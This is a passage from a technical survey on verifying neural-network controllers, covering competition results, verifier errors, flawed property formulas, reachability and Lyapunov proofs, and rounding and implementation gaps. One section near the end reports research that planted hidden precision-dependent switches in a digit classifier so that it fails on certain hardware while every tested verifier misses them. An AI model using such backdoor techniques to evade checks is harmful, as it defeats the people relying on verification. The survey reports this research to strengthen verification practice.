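*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is the best measure of what the tools can do. In the main track, the organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. As in 2025, the best tools used graphics processors to compute linear bounds and combined these bounds with branch and bound.

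| Benchmark | Adjustable values in a network | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Image recognition, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Image recognition, very large network | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

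Verification tools have become much faster, as the collision-avoidance benchmark shows. Its networks each have 300 neurons and five inputs, and they output turn advice for an aircraft. When researchers first posed the benchmark's problems, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The cooling-tower network had only three inputs and about a tenth as many neurons, so its size should no longer be an obstacle to verification.

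The properties checked on networks with millions of adjustable values cover very small sets of inputs, so these results are less impressive than they look. The usual task is to prove that a network's answer stays the same when the pixels of one particular image change slightly. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A control engineer normally needs a proof for the whole operating range, which is much harder for a network with many inputs. LIGO's mirror network, which reads a second of past errors and commands, has hundreds of inputs and would be far harder to verify than a cooling tower controller.

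Verification tools also fail on some problems involving smaller networks. On one benchmark of 60 problems about image classifiers, the winning tool solved 63%. The benchmark's designer had chosen 36 of the problems because that tool had earlier taken more than 100 seconds on them or found no answer after 1,000 seconds. The drone benchmark concerns the stability of a whole feedback loop. Its network has just 275 adjustable values, but only two tools solved every problem, and the others completed no proofs.

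### When the verifier is wrong

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the 2026 competition, the organisers marked at least one answer incorrect for eight of the 13 tools. These errors include false alarms (missing or invalid counterexamples) as well as false proofs, and the published totals don't separate the two. Agate had the most errors, 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. A newer version of nnenum had 58, nearly all on one sentence-classification benchmark, and the winner had one.

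α,β-CROWN's single error was on a benchmark that some of its own developers had proposed to catch false proofs. They built networks with counterexamples that ordinary search methods have trouble finding. Another benchmark encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, so wrong answers are always detected. On most other benchmarks, nobody knows the right answer in advance. The organisers penalise a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof counts as correct if no tool finds one.

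This makes some results hard to interpret. On a benchmark of 200 image-recognition problems, a tool called ACT reported proving every property, while the winner proved 123. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Its method may suit these networks, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably not be penalized.

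Using more than one tool offers some protection, because agreement between two independently written programs is better evidence than either program's answer alone. Vibecheck, the runner-up, solved 92% of the problems without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and it uses several of the same techniques as the winner, so the two could share a mistake. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each tool to write out its proof in full so that a second, much simpler program can check every step.

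The organisers also became stricter about rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could receive points. Now a counterexample's input must satisfy the original conditions exactly, and an output that only nearly violates the property no longer overturns another tool's proof. Even under these rules, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on a PLC, which rounds every result.

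### From a requirement to a formula

A sound tool can still prove the wrong thing if the formula doesn't match what the engineer wanted. Fink and colleagues describe a division of labour, based on recent standards, in which a safety engineer derives a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into specific limits, and an expert in formal methods writes the formula. The three specialists use different vocabularies. Control engineers, for example, think in terms of convergence and stability, whereas the tools need sets of inputs and outputs. The specialists commonly need several rounds to agree.

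The fan-speed limit is about as simple as requirements get. In words, the fan runs at 60–100% in ventilation mode. As a formula, for every x in X:

if mode(x) = ventilation, then 0.6 ≤ speed(x) ≤ 1

The assertion printed in the study does not match this check. A PLCverif assertion states what must always be true, and the one for the fan requires the tower to be in mode 0 with a speed outside the permitted range. It lacks the NOT that begins the other five assertions, which reverses its meaning. As printed, it would fail on almost any input, including every input for which the network behaves correctly. It also uses mode 0 for ventilation, while the monotonicity assertion uses mode 2, so at least one of them appears to name the wrong mode. These may be printing errors that are not in the team's own files, and the simulator supports the result for the fan.

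Fernández Adiego's slides contain a similar example for an ordinary PLC program. The requirement is "If Output1 is FALSE then Output2 is TRUE", but the formula beside it requires that Output1 is false *and* Output2 is true at the end of every cycle. A program that sometimes sets Output1 to true could meet the requirement and still fail the check. The formula is mistakenly stricter than the requirement, so any program that passes the check also meets the requirement.

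Requirements can also interact. The same slides list a second requirement, that Output2 is false whenever Input1 is false. Together, the two requirements force Output1 to be true whenever Input1 is false. Neither requirement states this, so an engineer who reads them one at a time could easily miss it.

Sometimes the formula is weaker than the requirement because the tool cannot express the full requirement. To check monotonicity fully, a tool must compare the network's outputs for two sets of temperatures, one higher than the other. The cooling-tower team instead chose one reference point and checked that the network selects ventilation whenever the three readings exceed 23.6, 23.0 and 14.1. A network could pass this check and still violate the requirement elsewhere. The competition's file format could not express such comparisons either until 2026, when a new version allowed properties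 involving several copies of a network. Four tools have already used it to find counterexamples to all 50 problems in a new benchmark on monotonicity in the collision-avoidance networks.

The robustness requirement concerns a slight change in the inputs, but the printed assertion only compares the mode in one cycle with the mode in the next, without limiting how far the temperatures may move in between. Every network that uses more than one mode would therefore fail the check.

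Engineers have a good chance of noticing a formula that is too strict, because it produces a counterexample for them to examine, but they usually don't investigate one that is too weak, because it passes. In the cooling-tower study, only the overflow property passed, and its formula may be too weak to detect the fault. In standard computer arithmetic, a number that grows too large normally becomes "infinity", and dividing infinity by infinity gives "not a number". Neither value counts as negative, so a check for negative outputs would probably pass even if the softmax had overflowed.

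An engineer can easily test the formula before relying on it by altering the network so that it clearly breaks the requirement, for instance by adding 100 to every score so that the softmax overflows, and running the check again. If the altered network also passes, the formula is wrong.

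## Can the whole feedback loop be proved safe?

A proof about a network's outputs leaves out the machine that receives them. A plant with one state variable is enough to show why this matters:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

Without control, x grows by 20% at every step. A network that computes u = −0.7x changes the loop to x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t), so x halves at every step. A faulty network that computes u = +0.7x makes x grow by 90% at every step. Yet both networks pass a static check that the command stays between −0.7 and 0.7 while x lies between −1 and 1.

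A correct output limit can even cause the failure. Suppose an engineer caps the good network's command at 0.15 in either direction to protect an actuator. For small x, the loop works as before. Above x = 0.75, the plant adds more at each step than the capped command can remove, so x keeps growing.

Something similar happened with ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) recount in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that several research groups verified input–output properties of neural networks for ACAS X, but later work found flight paths on which such networks led the aircraft into near mid-air collisions.

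### Following every possible state

A tool can prove a loop safe for a limited time by computing reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state the loop can be in after a given time, from a given set of starting states. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for that long. Exact sets are rarely computable, so tools compute over-approximations, which contain the exact sets but may include extra states. If an over-approximation contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive because the loop may still be safe.

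From any start between −1 and 1, the example loop ends up within ±0.125 after three steps. For the first step, interval arithmetic bounds 1.2x within ±1.2 and u within ±0.7, then adds them to get ±1.9. To reach 1.9, x would have to be 1 in the plant's equation and −1 in the network's input at the same moment. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't track that both are the same x, and the error recurs at every step.

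| Method | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | ±0.5 | ±0.25 | ±0.125 |
| Intervals | ±1.9 | ±3.61 | ±6.859 |
| Intervals, start split into 10 pieces | ±0.64 | ±0.59 | ±0.80 |
| Intervals, start split into 100 pieces | ±0.51 | ±0.28 | ±0.19 |

Evans and Armellin (2026) call this the dependency problem in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*. They also describe a wrapping effect, which appears with two or more variables. If x and y are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, the true set is a diagonal line, but a pair of intervals describes the whole square around it.

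Splitting reduces both errors because each piece is small, although in the table the ranges start to grow again after a few steps. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten pieces per variable, a plant with 12 variables requires a trillion pieces.

Zonotopes keep the link between x and u by giving each uncertain quantity a name. If the starting state is x = e, where e lies between −1 and 1, the next state is exactly 1.2e − 0.7e = 0.5e. A real network is not linear, so the tool replaces it with a line plus an error that has its own name. If that error is at most 0.05, the next state becomes 0.5e + 0.05e′, and each later step shrinks the old errors and adds a new one. After three steps the range is ±0.21, compared with ±7.18 for intervals with the same error.

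Taylor models also keep curved terms. They describe the state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Suppose the plant had an extra term 0.1x². A Taylor model would keep the full expression 0.5x + 0.1x², which gives the true range, from −0.4 to 0.6. A simple zonotope replaces x² with an unknown between 0 and 1, which gives a wider range, from −0.5 to 0.6.

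### What the tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, has had a category for neural-network controllers since 2019. In the 2026 round, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools worked on 12 simulated benchmarks. The networks had at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than the largest networks that verifiers can handle on their own. This selection shows how long three of the tools took on the same hardware:

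| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Robot, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
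| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No proof | Not reported | No proof |

The two robot rows differ only in how the developers trained the network. For the robust version, they adjusted the weights using sets of nearby states instead of single points, and CORA needed about 1/180 as much computing time. An engineer who wants a proof should therefore plan for it during training.

Docking has only four variables and linear plant equations, but no tool has solved it. Sasaki and colleagues blame the requirement, a speed limit that depends on the square root of the distance to the other craft. Some permitted starts are also very close to that limit. At the corner of the starting set nearest the other craft, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted start is 0.396, so even a slight over-approximation crosses the limit. JuliaReach did prove the requirement after its developers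 halved the range of starting velocities.

Frequent commands also make proofs harder, because each step can add error. In a benchmark that balances a pole on a cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. CORA was the only tool to prove that the pole settles, and its proof covers only a starting range cut to 40% of its original width in each variable.

The competition also has a closed-loop version of aircraft collision avoidance, with another aircraft about 130 feet below. Each second, a network advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold. The benchmark requires the vertical gap to stay at or above 100 feet for the first ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved this for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. If the pilot always chooses the worst, only the slower descent passes.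 Both tools found violations at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. These are not actual near-collisions, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting during the ten seconds tested.

Overall, the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. The main change was speed. For example, JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Where the looseness comes from

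*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to the whole loop. Its method, CLIPPER, lays out all the time steps as one long calculation and puts straight-line bounds on both the plant's equations and the neurons. It can pass bounds through both together while keeping track of how each state depends on earlier ones. If the bounds are too loose, it can split the starting set, a neuron's range or the state at an intermediate step. With the same number of pieces, splitting intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting the starting set alone.

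The team tested CLIPPER on 12 ARCH-COMP problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. It solved ten, taking 0.1 to 865 seconds each on a workstation with one graphics card. CORA, the next best tool, solved eight. In four of the 12 problems the requirement is false, and solving them meant only computing the sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true requirements, but not those for the quadrotor and docking problems.

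CLIPPER never split a neuron, because it always estimated that splitting a state would tighten the bounds more. Most of the looseness came from the plant's equations. In one problem, only seven of the network's 500 neurons could switch between on and off in the first pass. For small controllers, an engineer who can't get a proof should look at the plant model before shrinking the network.

Large networks may be different. Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on an emergency-braking system whose controller reads camera images, with a second network simulating the camera. The plant is linear with two variables, distance and speed. Earlier work had left 3,868 of 10,000 combinations undecided, and CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them. The team expects the rest to need neuron splits as well.

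#### The same loop with two verdicts

CLIPPER requires a plant model that moves in steps, so the team converted the benchmarks' continuous equations with Euler's method, which assumes that rates of change stay constant during each step. The conversion changed some of the results. Two controllers for a cart on a spring passed in ARCH-COMP, but sampled runs suggest that they miss their goal in the stepped version. A pendulum controller also passes in one version and fails in the other.

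An undamped spring swings with constant amplitude, but Euler's method with half-second steps makes the amplitude grow by a factor of √1.25, or about 12%, at every step, so it roughly triples in five seconds. The proof tools can be correct in both cases, because the two sets of equations describe different plants.

Timing has a similar effect. One ARCH-COMP tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously. Under that assumption, it found that the pendulum controller could violate its safety requirement. The other three tools had proved the same controller safe, assuming a new command every 0.05 seconds.

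### Two spacecraft controllers

Evans and Armellin studied longer flights with more realistic tasks. In one task, a network steers a spacecraft towards a target in orbit for up to four hours, choosing the thrust direction from the craft's position and velocity. The starting position may be off by 55 metres in one direction and 150 metres in the other.

The method describes the closest approach to the target as a fourth-degree polynomial in the starting position. If the polynomial's estimated error exceeds a tolerance, the method cuts the starting region in half and computes new polynomials. It ended with 35 pieces and bounded the result in each. A miss of 5 metres at 0.01 metres per second would just pass. Thirty pieces passed, covering 92.2% of the starting region, and the five that failed were at its edge.

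The other network steers a spacecraft from Earth to Mars over about 1,114 days. The team set the limit on its arrival speed relative to Mars at 10% above 296 metres per second, the highest speed among 10,000 optimal flights. The analysis produced 478 pieces, and in two directions even the smallest deviation from the planned start led into pieces marked unsafe. Evans and Armellin write that one could call this controller inadequate.

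That judgement may be too strict, because the method marks a piece unsafe if its upper bound exceeds the limit, even if no flight from that piece does. A tiny deviation changes the arrival speed only slightly, so any real violation may lie at the far side of the piece. Splitting the piece more finely would help show whether there is a violation and, if so, where.

The "safe" label is not a strict proof either. A fourth-degree polynomial leaves out higher-order terms, and the team estimates their size by extending a curve fitted to the lower-order terms. This works well if the terms keep shrinking in the same way, but that is not guaranteed. The analysis also varies only the starting position and includes no sensor errors or outside disturbances. It is still useful for comparing controllers because it covers the starting positions between those sampled in an ordinary simulation study.

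### Working backwards from failure

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) allows for errors in what the controller reads. The method works backwards from the failure states. For each state, it calculates the smallest margin to failure that sensor errors and disturbances could together produce within a fixed time. If that margin is positive, the state is safe for that time.

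When the loop includes a neural network, the method uses a network verifier to bound the commands that any reading within the error range could cause. It then assumes the worst command within those bounds. Lin and colleagues apply the approach to an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a taxiway and to a rover with a neural-network controller.

Standard versions of this calculation store a value for every point on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, three variables require a million values and 12 require 10²⁴, so the approach suits systems with few state variables.

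For the capped controller from the start of this section, the answer depends on how much time the proof covers. If failure means that x exceeds 1, every start above 0.85 fails within five steps, and every start above 0.757 fails within 20. A start at 0.8 fails on the ninth step, so it can be proved safe over five steps even though it later fails. A controller that runs for months therefore needs a proof that covers more than its first few seconds.

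### Proofs without a time limit

A Lyapunov function V removes the time limit by assigning a number to every state, somewhat like the energy of a ball in a bowl. It must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step of the loop:

V(x(t+1)) < V(x(t)) whenever x(t) is not at the target

In the example, V = x² works. Since x halves at each step, V falls by a factor of four each time, so this one calculation covers every later step. For the capped controller, V falls only while x is between −0.75 and 0.75, so the proof covers only starting values in that range.

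A persistent disturbance prevents the state from settling at exactly zero. Suppose something adds up to 0.1 in either direction at each step:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + d(t), with |d(t)| ≤ 0.1

If |x| is at most 0.2, the next state is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 in size, so the state never leaves that range. If the state starts outside the range, V falls and the state moves towards the range. If the sensor can also be wrong by 0.05, this changes the network's output by up to 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the range grows to ±0.27.

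A barrier function proves the weaker claim that the state never crosses a boundary, whether or not it approaches a target. For the disturbed loop with a perfect sensor, B(x) = 0.2 − |x| works. B is at least zero at permitted states and negative outside, and if it is at least zero at one step, it is at least zero at the next.

Such a barrier function may not exist. With a sensor error of up to 0.8, no barrier function can prove that this loop stays within ±1, even without the other disturbance, because the error can push the state to nearly 1.12. Lin and colleagues likewise note that barrier methods for uncertain sensors can fail if the error bound is too large.

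#### Training a network to supply the proof

Engineers may be unable to write down a suitable V for a complicated plant. They can instead train a second network to act as V, often alongside the controller, and then use a verifier to check the conditions. They train on sample states, search for a state that breaks a condition, add it to the training data and train again, until the verifier proves that no such state remains.

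A loop with two variables shows the cycle on a small scale:

p(t+1) = 0.5 p(t) + q(t)

q(t+1) = 0.5 q(t)

Both variables eventually go to zero, but p can rise first. Suppose training can adjust only the number c in V = p² + c q².

1. With c = 1, the search finds the state p = 0, q = 1. V rises from 1 to 1.25, so the candidate fails.
2. Training raises c to 1.5, which fixes that state. The search now finds p = 1, q = 1, where V rises from 2.5 to 2.625.
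3. Training raises c to 2. V now falls from every state except the target, and algebra can prove it.

A network has thousands of adjustable values instead of one, and the final proof needs a verifier. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues used a fast search for violations during training and ran the slower branch-and-bound proof only at the end. The fast search may miss violations, but the result doesn't depend on it catching them all, because the final proof has to cover every state in the claimed region.

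Progress has been harder for continuous-time plants. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that verification of learned barrier functions for these plants had not scaled beyond simple linear controllers. They attributed this to nonlinear conditions that few network verifiers could handle.

### Reusing a proof about the physics

Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, handles the physics and the network in separate steps. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that gives the permitted commands in each state. Engineers prove the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with continuously changing physical systems. The proof covers any controller that follows the rule, for any length of time. A network verifier then checks that the network always follows it.

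For the example plant with a disturbance of up to 0.1, suppose x must stay within ±1 forever. The envelope permits any command u for which

−0.9 ≤ 1.2x + u ≤ 0.9

since the disturbance can then push the next state no further than 1. The remaining question, whether the network satisfies this condition for every x between −1 and 1, concerns only its inputs and outputs. The good network passes, because 1.2x − 0.7x is never more than 0.5. The faulty network gives 1.9 at x = 1, and the capped one gives 1.05, so both fail. After retraining, an engineer would have to repeat only the network check.

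Teuber and colleagues illustrate the method with a car following another. The envelope always allows full braking, but it allows coasting or other accelerations only if the car could still avoid a crash by braking later. The network needs to obey the envelope only in states from which emergency braking can still prevent a crash, because the physics proof shows that the car never leaves those states.

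These conditions are often nonlinear. Stopping distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the team built a companion method, Mosaic, which breaks a nonlinear question into linear ones and uses exact reasoning to rule out false alarms. Mosaic currently works for ReLU networks.

The method proved safety without a time limit for vertical collision avoidance networks in some scenarios. In others, it listed all the regions where the network's choice broke the rule, and engineers could use that list to retrain the network or hand over to a fallback controller. The difficulty for a new instrument is defining the envelope. Aviation researchers had already worked out safe manoeuvres in detail, but somebody would have to do the same for a suspended mirror or a plasma.

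### When disturbances have no upper limit

Each of the proofs above that covers disturbances assumes they have a maximum size. Many noise models have no maximum, including the Gaussian noise in the LIGO team's simulator. Under such noise, the example loop will eventually leave any fixed range, so a proof can guarantee only a probability of staying within the range for a given time.

Suppose the disturbance is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05. The state then settles into a bell curve with a standard deviation of

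0.05 / √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.058

It lies outside ±0.2 in about one step in 1,900, which is several times a minute if the loop runs 100 times a second. With a limit of ±0.4, the chance of exceeding the limit at any point in a full day of running is below 1 in 25,000. But this figure depends on the bell curve being right far from its centre, where engineers have the least data, and a single electrical glitch of 0.5 would break the limit.

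Trial runs can also give a probabilistic guarantee. An engineer runs the loop 99 times under randomly chosen conditions and records the largest |x| in each run. If the next run's conditions are chosen the same way, the chance that its largest |x| exceeds all 99 recorded values is at most 1%. This method needs no plant equations and works for a network of any size, including one running on real hardware. Like the bounds from failure-free test hours, the guarantee holds only under the tested conditions, and lowering the 1% to one in a million takes 999,999 runs.

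### What the proofs assume, and how far they are from instruments

| Work | Time covered | Plant | Disturbances and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasaki and colleagues | 0.4 to 40 seconds | Known equations | Exact readings; almost no disturbances |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 10 to 50 steps | Known equations, converted to steps | A stated maximum, zero in nearly every benchmark |
| Evans and Armellin | Up to 4 hours in orbit, or 1,337 days to Mars | Known equations; error partly estimated | Uncertain starting position only |
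| Lin and colleagues | A fixed period | Known equations | Stated maximum for disturbances and reading errors |
| Teuber and colleagues, car example | Unlimited | Known equations; the car in front keeps a constant speed | Exact readings; a new command within a fixed time |

The proofs and assessments in these works concern equations that model vehicles, robots, pendulums and spacecraft, and none of the works proves anything about a controller running on a scientific instrument.

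The plant model for the LIGO mirror network is linear, which removes the source of most of CLIPPER's looseness. But the loop would still be difficult for current tools to verify, because its state includes the network's hundreds of inputs as well as the mirror's motion. The network also issues 256 commands a second, so CLIPPER's longest test, 50 steps, would cover only a fifth of a second. On DIII-D, where the network acts every 250 microseconds, 50 steps would cover 12.5 milliseconds.

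Slow plants are a better place to start because each step covers more time. The water bath gets one command a minute, so 50 steps cover 50 minutes. CERN's cooling-tower neural network is small even by ARCH-COMP's standards. The harder part would be finding equations for the tower and a bound on their error that holds in all weather.

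## Does a proof still hold on the real hardware?

Even with good equations for the cooling tower, a proof would cover only those equations and a network that computes with exact numbers. On the real tower, a small computer would run the network. It would round its results, read the sensors at intervals and take time to compute each command. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the difference between the verified network and the running program the implementation gap.

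The one-variable loop from the proofs above shows how such differences can matter. Its plant is x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), and its network computes u = −0.7x, so x halves at every step.

| Gap | What the proof assumes | What can happen in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Exact numbers | With commands rounded to the nearest 0.1, x never settles at zero |
| Delay | The command uses the current reading | With a reading two samples old, x swings back and forth by a growing amount |
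| Sampling | A new command at every step | If each command lasts four steps, those steps together multiply x by −1.68 |
| Sensor scaling | The reading equals x | With readings 3.2 times too large, each step multiplies x by −1.04 |
| Generated code | The program computes the network | A lost minus sign makes x grow by 90% per step |
| Plant drift | The plant's growth factor is 1.2 | At 1.3, a disturbance of up to 0.1 can push x to ±0.25 instead of ±0.2 |

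### Late commands

A sensor, a network and an actuator all take time. If the command uses a measurement that is two samples old, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − 0.7 x(t−2)

If x starts at 1 and the two earlier readings were also 1, the next values of x are 0.5, −0.1, −0.82 and −1.33. At −0.1, x has already passed its target, but the controller is still responding to a reading of 1 and pushes x further down.

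An engineer can find the long-run behaviour by trying solutions of the form x(t) = zᵗ, which gives z³ = 1.2z² − 0.7. The solution z = −0.62 dies out. The other two are a complex pair of magnitude 1.06, so they produce an oscillation that grows by about 6% per sample. Each swing takes about 12 samples and is roughly twice as large as the one before. For the network on DIII-D, two samples last only half a millisecond.

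With one sample of delay, the loop is still stable, and its oscillation shrinks by about 16% per sample. But the old proof fails here too, because the Lyapunov function V = x² can rise. For example, if x is 0 now and was 1 a step ago, the next value is −0.7. The engineer needs a new function that includes the previous reading. A gentler controller tolerates more delay. With u = −0.4x, the loop is stable at two samples of delay but settles more slowly.

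These gaps can also combine. A sensor that reads 50% too high does no harm to the original loop, and neither does one sample of delay. Together they give

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − 1.05 x(t−1)

and this loop oscillates with swings that grow by about 2.5% per sample. An engineer who checked the two gaps separately would approve both.

### What rounding does to a proof

Small industrial computers often use fixed-point numbers, and so do FPGAs, the reprogrammable chips in some accelerator controllers. A fixed-point number is a whole number with a binary point at an agreed place. With ten binary digits after the point, neighbouring values are about 0.001 apart, and dropping any further digits causes an error of up to that amount.

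Suppose the example's computer rounds every command to the nearest 0.1. When x is 0.06, the exact command is −0.042, which rounds to zero. The state then grows to 0.072 and V rises, contrary to the proved claim that V always falls. Finer rounding shrinks the region where this happens but doesn't remove it, so a fixed-point controller cannot satisfy that claim. It can still satisfy the weaker claim that x stays within ±0.1 once it is there, because the rounding error is at most 0.05 and acts like a disturbance of that size.

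Engineers can allow for rounding while designing a conventional controller. In *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, Abate, Bessa and colleagues describe software that accounts for finite precision as it generates a controller for a linear plant. A neural network gets its weights from training, so engineers have to allow for rounding afterwards.

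### Proofs with room for error

In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) extended VerSAILLE, which checks a network against a control envelope, to cover errors in sensing, computation and actuation. They first noticed that some envelopes leave no room for error. One example is a robot that can only drive towards a wall, under a rule that permits any speed that will not reach the wall before the next command. With exact numbers, the rule is always safe. But once the robot touches the wall, the only safe speed is zero, and a rounding error that turns zero into a tiny forward speed causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because repeated errors use up the extra distance. The problem disappears if the robot can also reverse.

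The method has three steps:

1. Check that the envelope is robust. In every state that the physics proof covers, it must permit at least one command that stays safe after any error up to a limit δ. The title refers to this step, a game in which a good demon chooses commands and a bad angel chooses errors.
2. Prove with a network verifier that the network's own commands stay within the envelope after any error up to δ.
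3. Generate fixed-point code whose rounding error is provably at most δ. A tool called Daisy chooses the number of bits, and a compiler turns the code into a circuit design for an FPGA.

The envelope for the one-variable example was −0.9 ≤ 1.2x + u ≤ 0.9. The good network keeps 1.2x + u within ±0.5, so the command u can be off by up to 0.4 without leaving the envelope. Rounding each command to the nearest 0.5 changes it by at most 0.25, so a program that did this would still keep x within ±1.

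Teuber and colleagues proved that the robot, with a simple formula as its controller, stays safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both the speed and the distance reading. A 32-bit version would have been far more accurate than necessary, so they used at most 17 bits, which cut the computation from 68 clock cycles to 30.

They then applied the method to networks for following a car and for avoiding a collision between aircraft:

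| Network | Neurons | Bits needed | Proof time, exact numbers | Proof time, with errors | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, any acceleration | 256 | 32 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 567 |
| Car, three choices | 256 | 32 | 59 s | 1 min | 579 |
| Aircraft, current advice "do not climb" | 270 | 42 | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 655 |
| Aircraft, current advice "do not descend" | 270 | 42 | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 656 |

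The first car network exposed a fault in an envelope that the original VerSAILLE work had proved safe. The envelope relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum, which real brakes don't do. The team had to revise the envelope and prove the new version safe before checking the network.

When a network chooses between fixed options, some inputs lie right on the boundary between two choices, so rounding always changes the decision somewhere. The proof therefore has to show that both choices are safe near such a boundary. This requirement is more useful than the cooling-tower study's robustness property.

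The networks needed many more bits than the robot's formula, even where the permitted error was large. A likely reason is that worst-case bounds on rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the true errors may be much smaller than the bounds. Giving each variable its own number of bits saved only 2 to 6% of the total. Speed would rarely be a problem, since 656 cycles take less than 7 microseconds on a 100-megahertz chip.

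The cycle counts come from the compiler, not from measurements on a chip. The guarantee assumes that the plant's equations are correct and that the compiler translates the code correctly. Under those assumptions, it is the most complete guarantee described here, because it covers unlimited time and a specific fixed-point program.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (Harikishan, 2024), a master's thesis, includes rounding error when computing reachable sets, the states a control loop can enter within a limited time. Its proofs therefore cover only that time. The software, Nexus, proves the loop safe for a stated maximum error in the network's output, then generates fixed-point code that stays within that maximum. Of 12 simulated benchmarks, Nexus proved seven safe with an error of 0.001 and eight with 0.00001. If a proof succeeds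 only with the smaller error, either the loop runs very close to its safety limit or the computed sets overestimate the reachable states by too much.

Another option is to convert the network by any convenient method and then prove that the old and new versions agree. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) summarises this work. The tools use interval propagation and optimisation, much like the static verifiers, to check whether two networks have the same outputs, exactly or within a tolerance. For the one-variable example, agreement within 0.4 for every x between −1 and 1 would be enough for the original proof to hold for the converted network.

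### The same network on two computers

Ordinary processors use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The result of a sum can then depend on the number format and on the order of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added hidden switches to a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that it would misclassify images on some computers and work normally on others. The switches were sums whose results depend on the precision of the arithmetic and the order of addition. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run on a graphics processor, dropped from 98.11% to 0.11% when it processed images one at a time instead of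 in groups of ten, because the group size changed the order of addition.

The team then ran eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the switch that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order. All of them correctly bounded the network's exact output, but such a bound is weak evidence of what a particular computer will calculate.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such switches, so the experiment doesn't show how often rounding invalidates a proof in practice. Its result matters most when a network comes from an untrusted supplier. The order of addition is easier to control on an instrument than on a graphics processor, where it can vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues note that if a program always adds in the same order, a verifier can give a valid bound by using that order and the same rounding rules. An engineer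 should therefore fix the number format, the order of operations and the compiler settings before the proof, and repeat the proof if any of them changes.

### Checking the program itself

A tool can also analyse the finished code, as PLCverif does for PLC programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on 912 small problems with known answers. Some of the code came from Keras2c, a converter that DIII-D also uses.

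One problem concerns SoftSign, a function that some networks use in their neurons:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but a very slightly larger x gives 0.93749994. A proof that a network meets a monotonicity requirement, like the one for the cooling towers, could therefore be correct for the network but not hold for the code that implements it.

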